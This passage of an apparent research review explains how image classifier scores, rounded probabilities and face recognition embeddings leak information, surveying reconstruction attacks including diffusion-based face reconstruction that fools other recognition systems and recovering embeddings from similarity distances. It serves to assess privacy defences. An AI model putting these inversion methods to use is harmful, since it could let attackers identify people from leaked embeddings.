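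| Scores available | Colour of the object (chance: 12%) | Size of the object (chance: 50%) | Average error in number of other objects (baseline: 2.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" only | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| 10–13 variants of "yes" and "no" | 36% | 65% | 1.67 |
| About 30–40 | 84% | 73% | 1.51 |
| About 500–600 | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |
| Only the 20 highest for each answer | 48% | 67% | 1.55 |
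| Internal state | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |

Some questions mentioned the object's colour or size, which slightly inflates the results in those columns. But the questions never asked about the other objects, and the scores still helped to count them. Many commercial services reveal up to 20 scores per word. This limit considerably reduced the leakage but did not stop it, and 100 queries were enough to train a predictor that beat chance. The predictors recovered facts about the scene and were not designed to rebuild the picture.

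### Rounding

There are fewer direct tests of rounding, but Teterwak and colleagues ran a similar test by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.74 to every score. Reconstructions from the robust network changed but still clearly resembled one another, while those from the standard network changed much more. Rounding to whole numbers typically moves a score by about 0.29, and rounding to one decimal place by about 0.03. Rounding to one decimal place would therefore probably provide very little protection, at least for networks like these.

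Rounding the probabilities is much more drastic. At two decimal places, any probability below 0.005 becomes zero. Since the probabilities add up to 1, at most 200 of 1,000 can stay above zero, and far fewer do when the classifier is confident. The low values that Dosovitskiy and Brox found most informative would mostly disappear. At full precision, an attacker can recover the scores, apart from an added constant, by taking logarithms of the probabilities. Yang, Chang and Liang did this because it improved their reconstructions. The missing constant contains a little information. In Teterwak and colleagues' robust network, it mainly affected the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction.

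Images can be reconstructed from hidden layers even after very coarse rounding. In two AlexNet layers with 4,096 units each, Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced every non-zero activation with the same positive number, and the reconstructions hardly changed. Nearly all the recoverable information was in which units were active. Class scores may behave differently because they have no such pattern of zeros.

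### Newer generators and face embeddings

Diffusion models have made reconstructions from scores more realistic. In *Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks*, Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues (2026) reconstruct pictures from 1,000 ImageNet scores, or faces from 40 attribute scores. They first train a substitute classifier with a built-in way to reach any desired scores. Then, as the diffusion model removes noise from a picture, they repeatedly adjust the picture to bring the substitute's scores closer to the target.

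The adjustment changes as little else as possible. For example, if the score is a + b and the stand-in also tracks b, then raising the score of (3, 5) from 8 to 10 keeps b at 5 and increases a from 3 to 5. This resembles metameric sampling. Ehrlich and colleagues describe each result as one sample from the pre-image, so it need not match the original pixel by pixel. The formula is exact for the stand-in but only approximate for the real classifier.

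Face recognition systems usually store an embedding of each face, often a list of 512 numbers, and compare embeddings to decide whether two photographs show the same person. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) trained a small network to translate one system's embeddings into the kind that an existing face generator takes as input. They then tested whether four other recognition systems would accept the generated faces as the original person, at settings where a stranger would pass about 1% of the time.

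On average, the other systems accepted 77% and 84% of the faces reconstructed from the embeddings of two ordinary systems. For four systems designed to protect privacy, the figures ranged from 68% to 84%. Without the translation step, they were between 5% and 8%. The 1,000 test photographs showed people who were not in the training data, so the method had not memorised their faces.

Withholding the embedding may not be enough either. An attacker who learns enough distances between an unknown embedding and known ones can calculate the unknown one, just as the distances to three known landmarks are enough to locate a point on a map. *Do Not Return Similarity* (2019) finds that this can take fewer distances than the embedding has numbers, because real embeddings vary mainly in fewer directions. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025)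 describes attacks that adjust a picture until the system reports a high similarity, without calculating the embedding.

These attacks can succeed without recovering the original photograph. *DiffMI* (2025) points out that a face embedding discards details unrelated to identity, which makes exact inversion ill-posed, and its reconstructions preserve identity much better than pixel-level detail. A wrong background or hairstyle does little to protect someone whose face is in a leaked database if the reconstruction still passes as them. In other pictures, the missing details may be the sensitive part, and a realistic generator will fill them in even if the scores don't determine them. For example, a sharp reconstruction of a street scene could correctly show that people were present but get their number wrong.
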